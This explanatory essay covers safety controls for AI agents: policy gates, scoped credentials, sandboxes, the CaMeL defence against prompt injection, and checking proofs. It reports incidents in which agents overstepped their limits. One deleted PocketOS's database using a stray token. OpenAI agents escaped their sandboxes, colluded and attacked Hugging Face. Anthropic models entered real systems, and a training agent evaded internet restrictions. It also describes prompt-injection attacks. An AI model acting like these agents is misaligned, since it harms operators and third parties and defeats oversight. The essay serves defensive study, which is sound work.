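Gates cannot enforce much of what a shop owes its customers. They cannot guarantee that every valid refund request gets paid, for example, because a gate can stop an agent from acting but cannot make it act. Ray also considers gates that replace a forbidden action with a permitted one, such as a refund of 70 dollars instead of 120. These gates cannot enforce any more rules, but they can make blocking less disruptive.

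### Checking the rules before using them

A shop with dozens of rules will want to check in advance whether any rules contradict each other and whether a typing error keeps any rule from ever applying. Ray shows that for some rule languages, no program can answer such questions reliably.

The proof concerns languages with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so a tool that could always determine whether a set of rules ever forbids anything could also determine whether any given program ever stops. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that this is impossible, and they call such problems undecidable.

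The gate still works, because checking one refund against the rules is still a short calculation with a definite answer. But the shop can't count on a tool to always find faults in the rules before a customer does, though it may find some. FORGE, for example, describes useful but not always complete checks for contradictions and redundant rules.

The shop can also avoid the problem by using a simpler language. Ray describes one in which counters only go up, each test compares a counter with a fixed number, and a rule about one recipient never refers to another recipient's total. A program can always analyse rules of this type, although the worst case may take a long time. Daily caps, "log in before looking at an account" and "send nothing after access is revoked" all fit. "A customer's total refunds must not exceed their total purchases" does not fit, because it compares two running totals.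 The gate can still enforce that rule, but Ray's assurance that a program can analyse the whole set no longer applies if the set includes it.

### Turning a written policy into code

Most companies write their policies in prose, and someone has to turn them into rules that a program can apply, which takes time by hand. Mondl and colleagues describe earlier work by Hong and colleagues, who wrote enforcement code for 23 of the 88 rules in the written policy for a medical records agent.

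Mondl and colleagues had a language model write the code instead, translating the policy into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A conventional program then checked the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, while a second model judged whether it matched the original text. The process repeated until the rules passed.

The resulting rules covered more of the policy than the handwritten ones, but the test is a poor measure of whether they are usable. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent through the new gate. On ordinary tasks where the agent already worked under Hong and colleagues' rules, the new gate blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. A live agent might have responded to the first block by asking for the missing confirmation, but a replay cannot show this. Still, a gate that blocks nearly every change will always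 score well on coverage. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn the protection off altogether if the rules are too narrow.

Yu and colleagues examined the errors that occur when a model translates instructions into rules. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two login tools, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status. Some rules referred to tools that did not exist. A person reading such instructions would understand what the author meant, but a gate applies them literally.

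Their system finds many of these faults by checking each rule against the list of tools and the arguments they accept. It had to repair or reject 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer. The check was still needed with a stronger model, because 6 of that model's 91 candidate rules relied on an argument that the tool does not accept.

Other rules look sound but fail in use. Yu and colleagues test for this by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent completed the task correctly. During development, one rule refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in those conversations, a clear sign that the rule was wrong. The shop could run the same test on last month's refunds before it turns on a new rule.

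In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) consider this translation the main bottleneck in the field. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Planning problems are probably harder to write down than a refund limit, so these figures may not apply to the shop. The reviewers give seven of their nine main findings their lowest certainty rating.

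The choice of language affects which rules the shop can write and how it can check them.

| Language | Used by | Can a rule depend on earlier actions? | Checks described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Reddy and colleagues | Yes, if the programmer stores the history | Comparison of each block with the correct solution |
| Cedar | Mondl and colleagues | Not without a separate store of past actions | Syntax, contradictions, rules with no effect |
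| Datalog | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | Yes, including chains of influence between documents and actions | Contradictions and redundant rules, not always completely |
| Lean | Sankar and colleagues | Yes, including "has happened before" and "has held since" | Proof that the program applies the rules as defined |

None of these checks can resolve an ambiguous clause. The policy's owner has to make business decisions such as whether one "yes" from a customer may cover three changes to a booking. In the Lean project, a model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final policies contained 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines. A careful person can read that much, which is a practical reason to keep gates small.

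### An airline test of gates

Reddy and colleagues tested whether simple gates help an agent complete its work. They used the airline part of τ²-Bench, in which a simulated customer asks for changes to a booking. Some tasks require the agent to act and others require it to refuse (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The score depends on whether the database ends in the right state. The tools are permissive; the cancellation tool, for example, will cancel any existing booking, even when the policy forbids it.

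The agent, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, attempted 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts and completed only 8% of the tasks all five times. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong at the end but no tool had reported an error, so an operator would have seen nothing unusual.

The researchers then added four gates, each a short program that checks a proposed change against the database. The gates covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not yet read. The success rate rose to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A repetition with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

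A gate can raise the success rate because a forbidden change often ruins the task. Once the agent has cancelled a booking it should have left alone, the final database is wrong whatever it does next. If the gate blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, the agent can still complete the task. Consistent with this, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. On the other 24 it rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

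The gain is smaller than the 78% figure might suggest. The original agent failed 176 times, and with the gates it failed 31 fewer times, a reduction of about 18%. The four rules must therefore have missed the causes of many silent failures, or the agent failed to recover after a block. In one task it hit the same gate repeatedly and never found a permitted solution.

The gates also varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues checked each block against the correct solution to the task. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked an action. The baggage gate was right in 2 of 42 cases, a precision of 5%, so almost every action it blocked was one the agent should have taken. Both gates are deterministic and came from the same written policy, but that did not make the baggage gate reliable.

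Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the 12-point gain. Their count of correct blocks supports this, but their test of removing gates one at a time is weaker evidence. The test started with five gates, including a candidate they later dropped. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6. The direction of these changes fits their conclusion, but losing the gate responsible for most of the gain would probably lower success by more than 2 points.

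The cancellation gate did best in a task where the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy does not allow. On GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1, the agent with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, while versions without them did so at most once. The gate reads the booking record, so the false information does not affect it.

Gates did not improve results in two control experiments where the tools already rejected many bad calls. In the retail part of the benchmark, whose tools refuse many forbidden changes, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 with gates. The drop could be chance, although a bug in one of the gates explains most of it. In a separate tool-use benchmark, where bad calls usually produce an error message, the gate had nothing to block in 200 tasks. A shop whose refund tool already enforces the limit does not need a gate that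 repeats the rule, at least for completing tasks.

With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is weaker because the researchers did not repeat the experiment and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The gates also made performance worse on three tasks. The stronger model still proposed forbidden changes, and the gates blocked at least one in 43 of 250 attempts.

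The researchers wrote the gates using the same policy and tasks they tested them on, and the repetition used new attempts at those tasks, so the results may not carry over to other policies or tasks. They also did not try a more forceful prompt, or a gate that blocks without giving a reason, so some of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block.

### Tests on newer models

Gates can still help models newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. FORGE ran the same airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the gate raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, which supports the uncertain result that Reddy and colleagues obtained with the same model. Gemini, the best of the three without a gate, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On the retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The gate seems to increase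 task completion less when the model is stronger, though three models are few to judge by.

Other tests count forbidden actions directly. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the share of record changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% with the gate. In retail it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, which still left 40 forbidden changes. A gate that enforced the full policy would have let none through, so the automatically translated rules must have missed part of the policy. The airline agent also attempted far fewer changes with the gate, 116 compared with 353.

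Sankar and colleagues tested five open Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. The success rate was 72.7% without the gate, 70.9% with a gate that gave reasons, and 68.9% with one that only reported that the call had not run. With the gate, a model acting as judge still found a breach of the written policy in 6.5% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without it. Some of those may be the judge's mistakes, but the judge also checked requirements that the formal policy leaves out, so agents can follow all the formal rules and still breach the company's written policy in a fair number of conversations.

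The blocked calls give some idea of what agents get wrong. Of the 1,702 calls this gate blocked, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation and 268 concerned a record that did not belong to the customer.

One study in Dantas and colleagues' review found the opposite. Its gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The tasks, the models or the coverage of the rules may explain the difference, and Dantas and colleagues want independent replication before anyone relies on the result. All of these studies used models whose makers have since released better ones. The effect on task success could well differ for a current model, but the gate should block actions just as reliably if the conditions for the guarantee still hold.

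### What a correct gate lets through

Even if the shop has met all those conditions and its rules match its intentions exactly, the gate will still allow a refund for a parcel that did arrive. The refund complies with the policy because no record shows that the parcel arrived.

Yu and colleagues observed a similar case when they tested a banking agent on text in which an attacker had hidden payment instructions. Their rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. In 288 trials, no money reached the attacker's account. But in 8 of them, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for and sent it to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits even though the user loses the money.

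The shop might respond by tightening such a rule, but it already blocked some legitimate work. When the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the gate refused because the account number appeared only in that file. A rule based on where an account number came from can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one. Across ordinary banking tasks, the success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%.

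Invented identifiers are a less obvious problem. If the model makes up an order number, the gate blocks it when no such order exists or when the order belongs to another customer. But if the number matches a different order by the same customer, every check can pass, and the shop refunds a lamp when the customer returned a coat. The existence check alone gives little protection if a shop numbers its orders consecutively, because almost any number up to the latest one is real.

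Existence checks can be dangerous if outsiders can add entries to the list being checked. Coding agents sometimes invent the names of software packages. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, describes how attackers can register such names in public package collections and fill the packages with malicious code. The invented name then passes the check, and the agent installs the attacker's program.

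A stricter rule accepts only identifiers that an earlier look-up in the same conversation returned. This stops invented identifiers, but the model can still pick the wrong order from a list of five. Reddy and colleagues' gate, which prevents changes to unread records, is roughly this type of rule, and 20 of its 90 blocks were wrong.

The model can also invent a reason for a refund. Many refund tools have a reason field that accepts only values from a fixed list, such as "damaged on arrival". If the customer gave no reason and the model picks one from the list, the field is valid and the refund may go through. Some of FORGE's airline rules take the reason for a cancellation from the customer's messages, so the model can't invent one, but the customer can still give a false reason.

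A cap on daily refunds still limits the total cost of such mistakes, but it has to leave room for normal business. If ordinary refunds average 40 dollars and the shop pays nearly all of its 10,000 requests, it pays out about 400,000 dollars a day. A cap of 500,000 dollars would still allow 2,500 extra wrong refunds on an average day. A cap per customer can be much tighter, because few honest customers need more than two or three refunds in a month, but it is less effective against someone who can open new accounts.

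## Limits on what the model can reach

A gate has to examine each action and decide whether to allow it. The shop can avoid some of those decisions by giving the agent fewer permissions. If the agent's account at the payment provider can only return money to the card that paid, the agent cannot send a refund to a stranger's card, and no program has to recognise the attempt as forbidden. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that each person or program gets only the permissions its work requires.

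A company can limit an agent's reach by restricting its credentials, restricting the computing environment it runs in, and strictly separating the instructions it follows from the data it reads. Each method depends on its own set of trusted components, and each still allows the agent to do some harm within the limits.

### Narrowly scoped credentials

A program identifies itself to a service with a credential, such as a password or a token (a long secret string sent with each request). The service keeps a list of what each credential permits, called its scope. For the refund agent, this could work as follows.

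1. The shop creates separate credentials for the agent instead of lending it an employee's login.
2. The database credential can read orders but cannot change or delete them. The payment token can refund earlier payments but cannot make new ones or change the shop's bank details.
3. The harness stores both credentials and attaches them to requests, so the model never sees them.
4. The database and the payment provider compare each request with the scope of its credential and reject anything outside it.

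The last step resembles a gate, but it happens at the resource. An agent that bypasses a gate in the harness and contacts the payment provider directly has either no token or one with the same few permissions, so it gains no extra access.

These limits hold only if the services check permissions correctly, people set the scopes correctly, and the agent can't find a stronger credential. Even then, the agent can do everything its scope permits. It can refund the wrong order, or read one customer's address and reveal it to another.

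The boundaries users set for agents also tend to widen. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. The most common protection, found in 16 of them, was letting users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network addresses. But the boundary grows each time a user clicks "always allow", and the systems have no principled way of shrinking it. Wang and colleagues link an over-broad boundary to a serious accident in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database because its settings let it write to live systems during a development task.

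### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine, a technology news site, and Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, give largely consistent accounts of what happened.

1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
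2. It found a token in an unrelated file. The token's purpose was to manage website domains, but Railway gave every token full permissions.
3. Railway's interface carried out the deletion after a single request, with no confirmation step and no delay.
4. The volume held the production database and its backups, so both disappeared together. The most recent remaining restore point was months old.

Rental companies lost recent bookings and customer records. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, but Mondaq says the company got its data back after an outage of more than 30 hours. Techzine may have reported before the recovery.

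The agent later wrote that it had acted on unverified assumptions and broken its safety instructions, which many news outlets called a confession. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what caused that behaviour, because the explanation is also model output. PocketOS had put safety rules in the agent's instructions and they did not prevent the deletion, which is more useful to know than the agent's explanation.

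Separate backups would have saved most of the data, but the live database would still have been deleted and the rental companies would still have had an outage. If Railway had only required a second request to confirm the deletion, an agent intent on its fix could have sent one. Requiring a person's approval would probably have worked, and a delay might have too, if somebody had noticed in time. Limiting the token to website domains is the change that would most clearly have prevented the loss without a better model, because Railway's servers would then have rejected the deletion whatever the agent believed about the volume.

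Only Railway could have made that change, because it offered no narrower tokens. PocketOS could have kept the token out of any file the agent could read. That would also have prevented this deletion, but the company would have been relying on nobody ever leaving another token where the agent could read it. A more careful model might have asked before deleting anything, but PocketOS would have needed it to ask every time.

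### Sandboxes and network isolation

Scoped credentials work well when an agent uses a few known services. A coding agent also has to run programs, and nobody can list all the harmful ones in advance. The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run almost anything because little of value is within reach.

In a typical design, the harness starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and copies in only the files the task needs. The model's commands run on that machine and cannot read files on the real computer. A network filter outside the machine blocks all outgoing connections, or all except those on a short list. When the task is finished, the harness copies out the result and deletes the machine.

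Anthropic now sets rules of this kind for organisations that test how well its unreleased models can attack computers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a test sandbox should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the model. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, and the tester checks the configuration before every evaluation.

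The trusted base is larger for a sandbox than for a scoped token. It includes the software that simulates the machine, the network filter, the configuration, and every service that the sandbox can contact. Each exception made for convenience, such as access to a software package repository, therefore adds another program to the trusted base.

An agent in a sandbox can still ruin the files it has been given or write a faulty program that people later install elsewhere. It can also misuse any connection left open on purpose. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no boundary failed.

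A sandbox gives the refund agent little protection in its main job, because the refund tool is deliberately allowed to act outside it. A sandbox would help if the agent also ran code, for example to compare spreadsheets of returned goods. Isolation also makes an agent less useful. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent that is convenient but prone to accidents because it has no sandbox, with OpenAI's Codex, which is safe but hampered in its work because its container has no network connection.

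### Keeping instructions apart from data

An attacker can make an agent misuse its permissions by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. This attack, known as prompt injection, can work because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a model that provably separates instructions from data.

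CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a design that makes the separation outside the model. It develops an idea by the programmer Simon Willison, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. One model plans and requests actions but never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads untrusted text but cannot act. CaMeL adds a program that tracks where every piece of data came from.

Suppose an employee of the shop tells an assistant to email the courier's latest invoice to the address in Dana's note.

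1. The planning model, which CaMeL calls the privileged model, sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a language similar to Python: fetch the invoice, fetch the note, extract an address from the note, send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It allows only a restricted set of operations.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the note and returns the address as a structured value. It has no access to tools.
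4. The interpreter records the provenance of each value, meaning its source, together with what the system may do with it. The address now carries a label showing that it came from the note.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with a security policy. The policy might forbid sending company documents to an address from any source that outsiders can edit.

A hidden instruction in the invoice to forward the customer list as well would have no effect, because the program has no such step and the planning model never receives the invoice. An attacker who can edit Dana's note is more dangerous. The program would run unchanged with a false address, and only the check in the last step can stop that email.

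The trusted base consists of the interpreter, the policies, the labels that tools attach to their results, and the employee's original request. It excludes both models, at least for the claim that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program. The planning model can still write the wrong program, and the quarantined model can extract the wrong address. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that harmful data can reach the arguments of a tool call even when an agent follows no outside instructions. For example, if the amount on the courier's invoice is too high, CaMeL will pass on the wrong amount.

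Designers sometimes loosen such a system to keep it usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives the example of FIDES, a related design with an optional exception for values that have very few possibilities, such as "yes" or "no", on the reasoning that an attacker can exert only limited influence through them. The exception is switched off in FIDES's own evaluation. It would be risky at the refund desk, because a single "yes" to "did the parcel arrive damaged?" may be enough to get a refund.

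Estimates of how much useful work CaMeL prevents differ widely. They come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material they read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks while task performance stays comparable. *AutoDojo* (2026), an independent test on three parts of the benchmark, found a much larger drop in task performance. The table gives the most natural reading of its results, with task success measured without attacks and attack success measured on a fixed set of attacks.

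| Model | Tasks solved without a defence | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

The three models lost between 25 and 40 percentage points of task success. All three are small, and the planning model has to write a working program without seeing the data the program will handle, which is probably harder for a weak model. Larger models might therefore lose less, which could explain some of the disagreement. Some tasks do not suit the design. For example, an assistant cannot "do whatever Dana's note asks" if nothing in the note can influence the plan.

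AutoDojo also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence. It solved 70.2% of the tasks, and only 0.3% of the fixed attacks and 1.8% of the attacks AutoDojo generated succeeded. These averages are the best evidence in this section for investing in the model, because they favour buying one that resists attacks over installing CaMeL around one that doesn't. But the low rates give confidence only about the attacks tested, whereas CaMeL's separation prevents hidden text from adding a step however the attacker phrases it.

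CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings to the prompt when *ToolFence* (2026) ran it with the same model in both roles. The category closest to CaMeL's tracking in Wang and colleagues' review is letting users label data by how much they trust it. Eight academic papers had proposed something similar, but the reviewers found no production system that allowed it.

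CaMeL is also difficult to apply to the refund desk because it treats the user's request as trusted. That suits an employee's assistant, but the shop's agent takes requests from customers, some of whom are trying to cheat. The shop could give the planning model a fixed instruction such as "handle this return" and treat the customer's message as untrusted data. That might work for a standard return, but the model would have to plan a conversation without knowing what the customer wants.

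### Three boundaries that failed

All of these guarantees depend on the boundary working as its builders believe it does. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that some of their boundaries did not. The failures happened in training and testing, and in two of the three cases the companies had switched off the usual safeguards and asked models to attack computers. Those conditions were much harsher than a refund desk's, but the failures show which assumptions were wrong.

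**Hugging Face, July 2026.** OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internally hosted package service that did have internet access. OpenAI assumed that this exception was safe and that agents in separate runs could not communicate.

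The package service had previously unknown flaws, and it failed to isolate agents from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

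OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company did not detect the wider activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as an admission that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

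OpenAI then blocked all outgoing connections from these sandboxes, removed the package service from them, and stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also began requiring two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company paused some training in August and announced new security measures. METR did not examine these remedies, so the evidence that they are adequate comes from OpenAI.

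**Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed on 30 July 2026.** Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to the news from OpenAI. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. A misconfiguration had left the test environments, which an outside partner ran, connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Anthropic had assumed that the environments had no internet access, and the models were told so in the prompt.

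The models had no barrier to break through, and they used only basic techniques against the organisations. When signs appeared that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Claude Mythos 5 returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day the review found suspicious runs. It later admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Before restarting, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person, and it adopted the rules for outside testers described above.

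Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A few hundred test runs would very probably have missed a failure that rare, but someone could have found the cause in minutes by checking the network connection before starting.

**OpenAI's training run, 20 September 2026.** Two months after the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent in training could not find the answer to a search task in its stored copy of the web and managed to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

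The first assumption failed because of a gap in the network restrictions. The second held, since monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the run did not shut down automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it needed to stop. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

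OpenAI added controls at two independent layers, either of which would have blocked the connection. It abandoned the affected training run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing. The agent made the connection even though the training process had already correctly penalised this behaviour.

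### Poor configuration or more capable models

One reading of these incidents is that the companies did not enforce the limits they thought they had. Anthropic's case fits this best, because a closed connection would have kept the models off the internet regardless of their ability or intentions. The September incident fits too, since one more layer of ordinary network control would have prevented it. Even the Hugging Face breach involved familiar mistakes, as many agents shared one credential for the package service and OpenAI resumed testing before it understood what had happened in June. Mondaq takes the same view of PocketOS and notes that the missing precautions predate AI agents by decades.

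The other reading is that more capable models raise the standard a boundary has to meet. The main evidence is the Hugging Face breach, in which agents found vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers and shared discoveries so that each could build on the others' work. In OpenAI's data, agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the forbidden exchanges. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and predicts that many other models, including freely available ones, will soon reach similar abilities.

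OpenAI has some reason to prefer the second reading, because an unprecedented attacker is less embarrassing than an ignored alert. But the first reading doesn't fully explain the timing. Flaws and open connections like these are common, and most do no damage until someone finds and uses them. An older model that gave up after a failed search would probably not have found them. Capability mattered even in Anthropic's simple case, where one model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a system it could enter.

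I think the two readings are compatible once we ask whether each company had a guarantee or only grounds for confidence. OpenAI's belief that its sandbox was sealed seemed to be a guarantee, but it depended on the package service having no exploitable flaws. The service had such flaws all along, but earlier models had not taken the actions that exposed them. OpenAI therefore had only a record of the sandbox containing weaker models. That record was grounds for confidence but, like a clean test run, is weak evidence that the sandbox will contain the next model.

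Better models weaken some boundaries more than others. If Railway's servers do not accept an agent's token for deletions, the agent cannot delete anything there, however capable it is, unless it breaks into Railway or finds another token. A sandbox connected to several complicated services has more places where an agent might find a flaw. This is a reason to remove a power completely, rather than restrict it with software, wherever the agent can do its job without it.

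The agent's task also affects how hard it tries to get around its restrictions. The July test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed in their forbidden messages came from those 198. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. A refund agent told to satisfy every customer is in a similar position when a customer demands money that the policy does not allow, so the shop should give it a permitted way to say no.

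Instructions also help. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the prompt and harness of its Codex product cut the rate at which models attacked systems outside their task to less than 1% of the original, without changing the model itself. But if a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it.

OpenAI also concludes that a company cannot keep relying on a security guarantee it established once, because people keep changing the surrounding systems and small changes can combine to open a gap. It recommends using AI agents to attack one's own boundaries continuously. Anthropic asks testers to have each model try to escape its sandbox before the evaluation begins, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The shop could run a much simpler test whenever its provider installs a new model or someone edits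 a permission. It could use the agent's own credentials to attempt a few forbidden actions on a test account and confirm that each one fails.

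## Checking answers with proofs, tests and source look-ups

A refund agent with strict limits on its permissions can still tell a customer something false, and a coding agent in a sealed sandbox can still deliver a faulty program. The harm comes later, when someone relies on the statement or installs the program. Preventing that harm requires checking the work itself, and some work is much easier to check than to produce.

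For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but checking the answer 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a language model or a random guess.

### An untrusted author and a small checker

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) used this difference in effort to make software from strangers safe to run. Suppose a computer receives a program over a network, and the computer's owner wants to be sure the program will never touch other programs' memory.

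1. The owner publishes a safety policy written in logic.
2. The program's author sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiving computer works out, from the program itself, exactly which statement needs proving.
4. A small checker confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof ends in that statement.
5. The computer runs the program only if the check succeeds.

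The guarantee holds even if the program's author is careless or malicious. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer will usually derive a different statement in step 3, and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe. The trusted base includes the policy, the software that derives the statement and the checker, but not the author or the tools that found the proof.

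Proof assistants such as Lean, the language in which Sankar and colleagues wrote their gate, do the same for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof applies one of a fixed set of rules. If the starting assumptions, or axioms, are true and each rule leads only from true statements to true statements, then every line of the proof is true, including the theorem at the end. This holds no matter who chose the steps. If an author is wrong 999 times in 1,000, the kernel has to check many failed proofs, but it never accepts a false theorem. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues therefore treat formal proofs as a way around the unreliability of language models in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*.

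A checker that makes mistakes cannot fully make up for an unreliable model. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems, solves 400 and writes false proofs for the rest, and a reviewer accepts every correct proof but also 1 in 20 false ones. The reviewer then accepts 180 false proofs, so nearly a third of the 580 accepted results are wrong. These rates are invented, but in general, the less reliable the model is, the more the accuracy of the accepted results depends on the checker catching errors.

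### What a checked proof leaves to trust

The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and separate programs can recheck the same proofs.

Most Lean proofs rely on three standard axioms, but an author can add others, and a false axiom can make anything provable. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, also describes shortcuts. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without a proof. The command "native_decide" settles a question by running compiled code, which means trusting Lean's whole compiler as well. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those introduced by these shortcuts, so a program can reject proofs that use them.

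The statement is harder to check than the proof because only a person can decide whether it expresses what people wanted to know. Suppose a shop proves that every refund that is both above 100 dollars and below 50 dollars complies with the law. The kernel will accept the proof because no such refund exists, but the shop won't have learned whether its actual refunds are legal.

In some systems, the untrusted author of the proof also writes the statement being proved. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then looks for a proof. A person should at least read the translated statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

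### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI had been stricter in August, when it formalised the proofs in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and took responsibility for their correctness.

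The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. According to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Three cases are few, but one would expect this kind of failure when no proof checker has verified the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that have no Lean version.

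The missing proofs are more worrying because the prompt, which Thezvi quotes, told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was open. A kernel would make this instruction harmless by rejecting any invalid proof. Without one, the instruction encourages the model to bluff convincingly, much as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise reward guessing.

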